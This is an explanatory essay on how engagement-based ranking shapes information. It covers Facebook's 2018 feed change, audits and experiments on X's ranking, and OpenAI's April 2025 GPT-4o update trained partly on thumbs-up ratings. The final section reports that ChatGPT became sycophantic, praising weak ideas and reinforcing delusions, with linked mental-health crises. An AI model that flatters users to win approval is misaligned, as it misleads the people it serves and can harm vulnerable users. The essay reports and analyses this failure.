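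Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That may well be true, but the claim in the memos was narrower and concerned the incentives of people who post. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares. She added that the company had tested several versions before launch. Backstrom said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook employed a team to catch them.

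### Endorsements that crowd out the truth

Germano and colleagues use a model to show how giving extra weight to endorsements could make what people read less accurate, even if producers never adapt. They released the work as a working paper in June 2025 and published it in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2026.

People want to know some quantity θ, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with a private signal x, drawn from a bell curve centred on θ. Each news item carries a signal y, drawn from another bell curve centred on θ. Before clicking, people can see an item's rank and which side it is on, but not how extreme it is. Most prefer items from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top.

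After reading an item, a person may endorse it, for instance by liking or sharing it. This happens only if y is within half a standard deviation of the person's own x, and only if the person is the active sort. In the simplest version, the chance of being active is

p = 1 − exp(−z²/2)

where z is the number of standard deviations between x and a neutral benchmark that separates the two sides. The chance is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

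A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by an endorsement adds 1 + η. The platform sorts the items by popularity, the next person arrives, and the process repeats. Over many rounds, the traffic to items with signal y becomes roughly proportional to

(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) is how common such items are and μ(y) is the number of endorsements they get per click. The following values come from putting the simplest version of p into the working paper's formula for μ.

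| Item's distance from the truth, in standard deviations of x | Endorsements per 100 clicks | Popularity per click, η = 0 | Popularity per click, η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 1 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |

An accurate item has many potential readers who agree with it, but they rarely endorse anything. An item one standard deviation away has fewer such readers, but they endorse items so much more often that each click on it counts nearly four times as much. The most extreme items gain little because hardly anyone has views close enough to endorse them. Once the moderately extreme items reach the top, people who would never have endorsed them click on them because they are ranked highly, and those clicks help keep them there.

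In the simulations of Germano and colleagues, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6. Polarisation, measured as the gap between what the two sides read, rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, because the most active people found more they wanted to endorse. A platform maximising only engagement would therefore choose a very high η, while someone who cares only about accuracy and polarisation would set it near zero. Personalising the ranking, so that each side's clicks count for less in the other's feed, raises engagement and polarisation but has little effect on accuracy.

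These results depend on the assumption that people with extreme views endorse more. If everyone were equally likely to endorse what they agreed with, a higher η would instead improve what people read, because most people's signals lie near the truth and most endorsements would go to accurate items. Germano and colleagues support their assumption with research on over 10 million American Facebook users, in which people with strong political leanings shared a disproportionate amount of the political news but not of the sport or entertainment news. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) reports a similar pattern for several kinds of engagement.

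A more serious restriction is the assumption that the truth lies at or near the midpoint between the two sides, so that being extreme is almost the same as being wrong. The model cannot represent a dispute in which one camp is simply right, and Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may change when the truth lies far from the benchmark. They also leave out fact-checkers and networks of friends.

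Germano and Gómez later helped to test the mechanism on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw ten articles about one event from outlets across the political spectrum, picked one to read and said whether they would like or share it. In the main experiment, each person's choices changed the ranking that the next person saw. Some rankings ignored endorsements and were the same for everyone, while others rewarded endorsements heavily and were fully personalised. D'Ignazi and colleagues conclude that the second kind pushes people toward more extreme and more polarised reading. Because these rankings varied both features at once, the main experiment cannot show how much each contributes. It also scored articles by the outlet's slant and did not measure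 their accuracy.

### A tax on endorsements

Germano and colleagues propose charging the platform a small amount, τ, for every endorsement. The platform would then maximise

ENG(η) − τ × H(η)

where ENG is total engagement, meaning clicks plus endorsements, and H is the number of endorsements. Since a higher η produces more endorsements, it now also produces a larger bill, and the platform's best choice of η falls as τ rises. The logic is the same as for a tax on pollution. People who endorse an item affect what strangers see, and without the tax the platform has no reason to count that cost.

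The tax is attractive because no official would have to decide what is true or dictate how the ranking works, since regulators can audit counts of likes and shares. But it would suit some subjects better than others. Where people with moderate views endorse posts as readily as people with extreme views, endorsements help accurate posts to rise, and a uniform tax would make information worse. Germano and colleagues therefore suggest higher rates for subjects such as politics and health, though someone would then have to classify the posts. They also expect that a platform might respond by personalising more, in which case regulators would need to control personalisation too.

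### Surveys before and after 2018

Germano and colleagues treat the 2018 update as a large rise in η and look for its effects in opinion surveys. They use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group that was less exposed.

The Italian analysis used 26,558 interviews that the polling company Ipsos conducted between June 2017 and June 2018. Before the update, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate positions of centre-left, centre and centre-right. Afterwards, this share rose about 5 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among others. Affective polarisation, meaning warmth toward one's own party and hostility toward rivals, also rose more in the internet group. The paper's text reports this second effect as 0.9 standard deviations, but its table lists an estimate of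 0.067 and a standard deviation of 0.57, which works out to about 0.12 standard deviations.

The US data were 11,234 responses to six Pew Research Center surveys conducted between January 2016 and July 2019. The share of respondents who called themselves very liberal or very conservative was 19% before the update. It then rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media.

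These are large changes for one adjustment to a feed, and there are reasons to doubt that the feed caused all of them. The Italian survey had no question about Facebook, so general internet use stood in for it. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and the effect on ideology became statistically significant only in the third month after the update. Leaving out January to March made the estimates larger, which makes a passing campaign effect less likely, but an election can keep affecting online readers after the vote. The American surveys are few and irregularly spaced, which makes it hard to check that the two groups were following the same trend before the update. Neither survey measured whether people's beliefs had become less accurate, which is the model's most important prediction for collective inquiry.

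### The 2020 election experiments

Experiments during the 2020 US election provide contrary evidence. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Facebook's parent company, published two of them in *Science* in 2023. In one, they gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. In the other, they removed reshares from people's feeds.

According to Germano and colleagues' summary, people with the usual ranked feed spent more time on Facebook, liked more posts, and saw more like-minded sources and fewer moderate ones than people with the chronological feed. Removing reshares reduced time on the site and clicks on partisan news. Neither the chronological feed nor the removal of reshares had a significant effect on political attitudes, including affective polarisation.

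Two other results complicate the case that ranking is harmful. People with the chronological feed saw more material from untrustworthy sources, and people without reshares knew less about the news. Facebook's staff said that reshares carried a disproportionate amount of misinformation, but reshares also carried ordinary news.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues disputed the first of those results in a 2024 letter to *Science*. They pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency ranking measures around the election, while the experiment was running. These measures reduced the amount of unreliable news in the ranked feed, which the comparison group saw. The experiment therefore could not show that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation. The objection weakens the finding on attitudes less, because the two groups' feeds still differed considerably and their opinions did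 not. However, a comparison with the ordinary ranking might have found a larger difference in opinions.

Guess and colleagues noted as another limitation that their participants were a small fraction of Facebook's users and everyone else kept the usual feed. Removing reshares from a few thousand people's feeds gave parties no reason to change their posts, and the participants' friends still talked about what the ranked feed had shown them. If the 2018 update did its harm mainly by changing what parties and publishers produced, both groups in the experiment still saw the changed content. Three months may also be too short for attitudes to change. Germano and colleagues use these points to reconcile the null results with their own surveys.

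The argument is sound, but it only explains how the experiments could miss a real effect, and is not evidence that one exists. Changing individual feeds can also shift attitudes slightly but measurably. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which a browser extension applied on three platforms for six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the alternatives lowered affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, a quarter of the Italian estimate.

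Researchers would need to compare whole countries to detect an effect on producers, and Facebook may already hold the data. The company found in April 2018 that it was losing Android users in India because it relied on MSI, and by the end of September it was balancing MSI with more video in 11 countries. If Facebook released the list of countries and the dates, outsiders could check whether political parties in those countries turned negative more slowly than parties elsewhere, although Facebook did not choose the countries at random.

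## Twitter and X: what an engagement-ranked feed shows and what users say they want

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. Unlike the 2020 Facebook experiments, studies of Twitter did not need the company's cooperation, because every user could choose between two feeds. The "For you" feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and included some from accounts the user did not follow. The "Following" feed showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Researchers could compare one person's two feeds or pay people to switch.

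### The weights in 2023 and 2026

Twitter released its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Narayanan pointed out in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the code did not include the weights, which Twitter had to publish separately because staff adjust them so often. The software vendor PostEverywhere lists all ten weights.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| User replies and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
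| User replies | 13.5 |
| User opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post | 12 |
| User opens the conversation and likes or replies | 11 |
| User opens the conversation and stays two minutes | 10 |
| User reposts | 1 |
| User likes | 0.5 |
| User watches half of a video | 0.005 |
| User gives negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 |
| User reports the post | −369 |

A 2% chance of a reply adds 0.27 to a post's score, as much as a 54% chance of a like, and an insulting reply counts as much as a thank-you. The negative weights can cancel that gain, since a 0.1% chance of a report subtracts 0.37. Narayanan approved of the negative weights because they let users train the feed to leave out what they did not want. He was also glad that the formula seemed to ignore how long people paused on a post while scrolling, since people will pause on poor posts they would never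 repost. He was less impressed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four.

Musk had promised to keep the published code current, but according to Social Media Today, X never updated it. In January 2026, X published new code built around the Grok-based transformer. The May 2026 version lists 15 predicted actions, which now include pausing on a post. The transformer estimates all of them from a user's history of likes, replies and shares, so the ranking objective has changed much less than the model used to pursue it.

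That code came without weights, and researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) found it little help in understanding the feed. X added working weights on 13 August. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link now counted as much as 40 likes.

X keeps changing its weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick reads the early December release as weighting a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. One "not interested" therefore cancels about 79 likes, compared with 148 under the 2023 weights. X has also begun using Grok to label posts that solicit replies, and according to its notes, predicted replies will add nothing to those posts' scores. Mick could not confirm that this rule is active, because one of the switches is missing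 from the public code. If it is active, X is correcting its reply weight much as Facebook had to correct its comment weight.

### Two feeds from the same person

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited the older system in February 2023 with 806 American users. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the top of their ranked feed while an overlay hid it from view. The researchers also fetched the newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about the first ten tweets from each feed, in random order. Because each participant assessed both feeds, captured at the same moment, differences between the kinds of people who prefer each feed could not affect the comparison.

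The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations), partisanship (0.24) and hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24). They left readers feeling worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and calmer, reasoning that Twitter tested its rankings for their effect on retention. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety, the other three emotions in the survey.

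A partisan reader may see hostility that a tweet's author did not intend, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets. Its labels gave broadly the same results.

The survey also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer, so on politics users' stated preference conflicted with the preference their behaviour revealed. Economists generally trust behaviour more, since survey answers have no consequences for the people giving them, who may say what sounds respectable. But here the two feeds differed most in anger, and people plausibly react to angry tweets they would rather not see.

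The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The survey recorded how people felt right after reading each tweet, and those feelings may not have lasted. The chronological baseline is itself shaped by ranking, because people find accounts to follow through the ranked feed. Any change the ranking causes in what people write also affects both feeds, as in an A/B test, so the audit may understate the ranking's influence.

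### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues used the answers to build a third feed from the same tweets, about 20 per person. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The new feed contained the ten tweets with the highest scores, with ties broken at random. Its tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's ranking.

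Tweets in this feed also agreed with the reader more often. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from the loss of tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because attacks on the reader's own side disappeared, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. Losing the other side's tweets is a serious problem for collective inquiry, because people on the other side are often the most willing to point out a mistake.

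A less hostile feed may not have to be more one-sided. Twitter's ranking had picked about half of the 20 tweets, so the pool may have held few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided.

Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, who defined in-groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may favour their own race or religion mostly on impulse, but favour their own party on reflection too. If so, asking them what they want will not make their political reading more balanced.

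Other platforms besides YouTube also use survey answers to rank content. At a workshop, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that adding these answers to a ranking can improve retention. But the answers are scarce, so engagement still decides most of the order.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe how a hypothetical platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare, but can observe only their engagement, can still make them worse off. In their model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which cares whether the time is well spent.

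A simplified version of the model needs four numbers. Each item takes one unit of time, which the user could have spent on something else worth c. A worthwhile item gives the user v. After each worthwhile item, the next one is also worthwhile with probability q, so a session has 1/(1 − q) of them on average. When they run out, the reflective self wants to leave. Before each further item, however, the impulsive self wins with probability p, which adds p/(1 − p) worthless items on average. The results are

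items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − c)/(1 − q) − c × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3 and c is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| More worthwhile items | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.92 | 16.5 | −1.5 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen sessions, and an A/B test that measured only length would favour the third, which destroys most of the value. In general, a change that increases viewing harms the user when the number of extra worthless items times c exceeds the number of extra worthwhile items times v − c. With these numbers, that happens when the change adds more than two worthless items for every worthwhile one.

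The last feed has the longest sessions, but a user who could foresee them would be better off never opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement can therefore rise steadily until users suddenly quit. More engagement can be good or bad for users, depending on how the platform changed its content to get it, and total engagement alone is not enough to identify the change.

Lerman argues that software trained to predict behaviour will learn impulsive reactions most easily, because they are quicker and more frequent than considered ones and vary less between people. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that fits this argument well. People were more likely to choose recommendations based on what they actually wanted than those based on what they ideally wanted, and they enjoyed them more. But with these recommendations,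 they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

The survey in the Twitter audit only roughly measures what the reflective self wants, because people answered just after reading each tweet. The reflective self in the model wants worthwhile reading, which doesn't have to be accurate. For example, a satisfied viewer of flat-Earth videos might still consider the time well spent.

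### Switching the ranking on and off

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether weeks of exposure change opinions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had used the ranked feed before the experiment and 1,206 the chronological one, so the researchers could separately estimate the effects of turning the ranking off and on.

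The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For the three opinion measures and their combined index, a positive number is a shift in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
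| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No result in the last column is statistically significant. People who switched to the ranked feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also gave 4.7 points more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. These shifts in opinion about current events are modest, and people's attachment to their party did not change.

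Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by whom people followed. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly those of political activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned ranking off still followed the accounts they had found through it, so they kept seeing posts from those accounts. The 2020 Facebook experiments tested only the effect of turning ranking off, so they could have missed this kind of influence.

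The explanation is plausible but less certain than the effects. The data on followed accounts covered only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed. These people had also chosen to leave the default setting, and they were older and better educated than the rest. Reweighting the sample for measured differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways the survey did not measure. The opinion shifts also seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

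A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for some participants. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the ranked one. The share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose by more. The ranked feed is the default, so a user who never changed the setting saw less than half as much from news organisations. That matters for collective inquiry even if nobody's opinions change, because newsrooms produce much of the evidence that other people argue about. Gauthier and colleagues did not check whether individual posts were accurate.

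### The objective, the users and the owner

All these comparisons set the whole "For you" feed against a chronological one, so they cannot directly separate the effects of the engagement weights from those of subscriber boosts, content filters or posts from strangers. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, excluded posts from strangers by looking only at accounts that users followed. In September and October 2024, they used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared them with what 715 American users said they valued.

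Users' values correlated with those expressed in posts from the accounts they followed (average rank correlation 0.30), but correlated negatively with the values the ranking promoted from among those posts (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Replies may explain this. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted those values only weakly for Republicans and conflicted with them slightly for Democrats. Under the 2023 weights, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, so a Democrat who argues with conservative posts could be shown more of them and argue again. But the data on participants' own behaviour came from 149 people and 961 actions, of which only about 65 were replies. Epstein and colleagues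 say that the causal claim still needs testing. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the evidence in reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with, since the likes and reposts show the opposite.

The engagement objective is probably the main cause of the anger and hostility in the ranked feed. In the Milli audit, the ranking showed both left-leaning and right-leaning readers more partisan and hostile tweets, and reordering the same tweets by stated preference made the feed less angry. Facebook's staff had heard similar complaints about the ranking on their site, which had a different owner and used a different formula.

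The shift toward conservative opinions is harder to attribute to engagement ranking alone. If conservative posts drew more reactions on X in 2023, the ranking would have promoted them there, but it might promote something else on another site. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found a tilt toward right-wing content on Twitter well before Musk bought it, so the tilt can arise without his ownership, though he may have added to it. Wiedemann writes in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of the code favoured Musk's own posts. The subscriber boost would also have favoured conservatives if more of them paid for it, however much engagement their posts drew. Error is another possible cause. MediaPost (2026) reported that X had fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts users did not follow.

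Separating these causes would require ranking the same posts for the same people under different weights. Outsiders can now attempt this because X's May 2026 release includes a small trained version of its ranking model, although the small model may order posts differently from the live one.

Posts from conservative outlets fell from 3.2% of the feed to 1.3%, and posts from liberal outlets from 8.5% to 3.7%. Both groups lost more than half their share, so political favouritism does not easily explain the demotion of news. The cause could be a formula that rewards replies, if people read news reports without replying to them, or a deliberate penalty on news accounts or on links that lead away from the site.

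## ChatGPT: the April 2025 update trained on user ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days it withdrew the new version because the chatbot had become sycophantic. Such ratings might seem safer to optimise than clicks or replies because they are deliberate judgements, and in the Twitter audit, ranking tweets by what people said they wanted produced a calmer feed than ranking by predicted reactions.

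OpenAI published two explanations over the following week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to a focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 May, gave details of the training and the tests before release. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously.

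OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

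### The added reward

OpenAI trains each update with several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

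An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A user submits a weak business plan. The primary reward is 0.8 for a candid answer and 0.5 for a flattering one, but the chance of a thumbs-up is 0.3 for the candid answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. Training maximises

(1 − w) × primary reward + w × thumbs reward

where w is the weight on thumbs. Before training, the model flatters 20% of the time. The table applies the first section's formula for ideal training, with β set to 10.

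| Weight on thumbs, w | Flattering answer's reward minus candid answer's | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 1% |
| 0.25 | −0.10 | 8% |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | 40% |

In the middle row, the candid answer still earns the higher reward, but flattery is almost seven times as common as without the thumbs ratings. A fairly small change in weights can undo much of the primary reward's effect, even if the rewards themselves don't change.

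In its two accounts, OpenAI did not give the actual weights of the reward signals or report a test that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The first account lists thumbs ratings among the signals OpenAI already used to teach its models, so the April change may have given more influence to a kind of data already in use.

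### What the tests measured

OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for the April update and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. These offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests were mostly about malicious users rather than ordinary ones, such as a person asking for an opinion on a business plan.

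OpenAI next ran an A/B test, giving candidate models to small groups of users and comparing thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. The test could detect one kind of overoptimisation, in which training exploits errors in a reward model and produces answers that real users don't like. Users did like the answers, so the test confirmed that training had raised approval. It could not show whether the answers deserved that approval, because it measured much the same thing that the new reward had trained the model to increase.

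Some people who tested the model by hand reported that it "felt" slightly off, while others were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. It followed the quantitative results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The *New York Times* added details that OpenAI's accounts leave out, mostly from people it did not name.

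| Stage | What OpenAI published | What Hill and Valentino-DeVries added |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The small number of users who tried the version seemed to like it | Users of the winning candidate, called HH, were also more likely to return daily (four employees) |
| Testing by hand | Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off (one member) and opened a chat channel about sycophancy (three employees) |
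| Diagnosis | Several changes may have combined to weaken the primary reward | Training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked (no source named) |

The result on daily return matters most for the comparison with recommenders, but OpenAI has not confirmed it in either account. It is plausible, since OpenAI says its A/B tests measure usage patterns.

Oddly, people in the test liked a version that others mocked within hours. OpenAI's first account suggests that it had neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment may please someone once but irritate them by the tenth time, and a rating of a single answer would record only the pleasure. Another possibility is that most users still liked HH and the complaints came from a vocal minority. OpenAI watched user feedback that weekend but published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether ratings had fallen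 or the company withdrew a version that was still popular.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. This gives human testers more power to overrule users' approval, but they still have to recognise the problem.

### Local user preference optimisation

The thumbs reward added to the influence that user preferences already had on ChatGPT's training. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes an earlier method that OpenAI staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed some users two answers and asked which they preferred. Staff used these choices to create a signal for training GPT-4o. The description comes from unnamed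 people who worked on the training.

According to those people, versions trained heavily on this signal before GPT-4o's release scored little better than others on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put one anonymously on LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, it did far better than the company expected. One person who worked on the model recalled a "wow" bump in daily users, though the report gives no number. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because of the model's success.

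A choice between two answers to the same prompt is better evidence than a thumbs-up in one respect, because the user can compare the answers. But the user still chooses before checking either one. If such choices had shaped GPT-4o since before its launch in May 2024, OpenAI could not remove their influence by undoing one update.

### The version that came back

OpenAI described the restored version, a late-March update that staff called GG, as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

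The most serious reports also mainly concern versions of ChatGPT other than HH, which was live for only a few days. Altman and other leaders had already received emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT also told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. A colleague who knew some mathematics could have corrected him in minutes, but he was consulting a chatbot that agreed with him.

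These cases cannot show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, since some of the people might have become ill anyway. OpenAI considers that question open. It estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of 800 million people. That estimate does not answer the question either, because it has no comparison group of similar people who did not use a chatbot.

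In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

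Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" that October, according to four employees who could see the message. He wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman told staff in another memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave the top of LM Arena as an example of where it should be. A spokeswoman told Schechner and colleagues that OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The company also said it had adjusted its training so feedback would not have too much influence.

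The reaction to GPT-5 suggests that users may not reject sycophancy even when they notice it. The people who wanted GPT-4o back had used both models and preferred GPT-4o. Some valued its help with creative work, and wanting a warm tone is different from wanting false agreement. But ratings don't distinguish between the two, so a company that trains on them to restore the warmth may also bring back some of the false agreement.

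### Retirement, the new Model Spec and the lawsuits

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. If the percentage covers all users, it understates the demand, because most users did not pay for a subscription and so could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI added that feedback about GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users set how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is.

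In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model is instructed not to say what it thinks people want to hear, and that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The old version also discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI released HH anyway. The rule itself matters less than how much weight training gives it when users' ratings favour breaking it, and the Spec does not set that weight.

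A group of state Attorneys General also wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI and the companion-chatbot maker Chai AI, about a rise in sycophantic outputs. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature drew users "further and further into engagement". A coalition of 42 states subpoenaed the company the same month. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) lists engagement hooks, memory and agreeable tone among the features under scrutiny.

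Eight more states sued separately on 14 October. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, and that it can reinforce delusional thinking. OpenAI points to its protections for children and its reminders to take breaks. It also told Levy (*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026) that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, though a small group could still be using it very heavily.

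No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI intended ChatGPT to be so agreeable. The evidence published so far supports a weaker charge, that the company kept training for approval after some of its staff warned of the danger, but even this charge depends on unnamed sources. The subpoena could produce better evidence, especially the figures from the A/B test of HH.

### Whether return visits show usefulness

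OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about how long people spend using ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and defends this by saying that a return shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

The rate at which users return should be harder to raise with empty praise than the rate of thumbs-up ratings. By the time users decide whether to return, they have had a chance to discover that the code did not run or the recipe did not work, and they can switch to a competitor.

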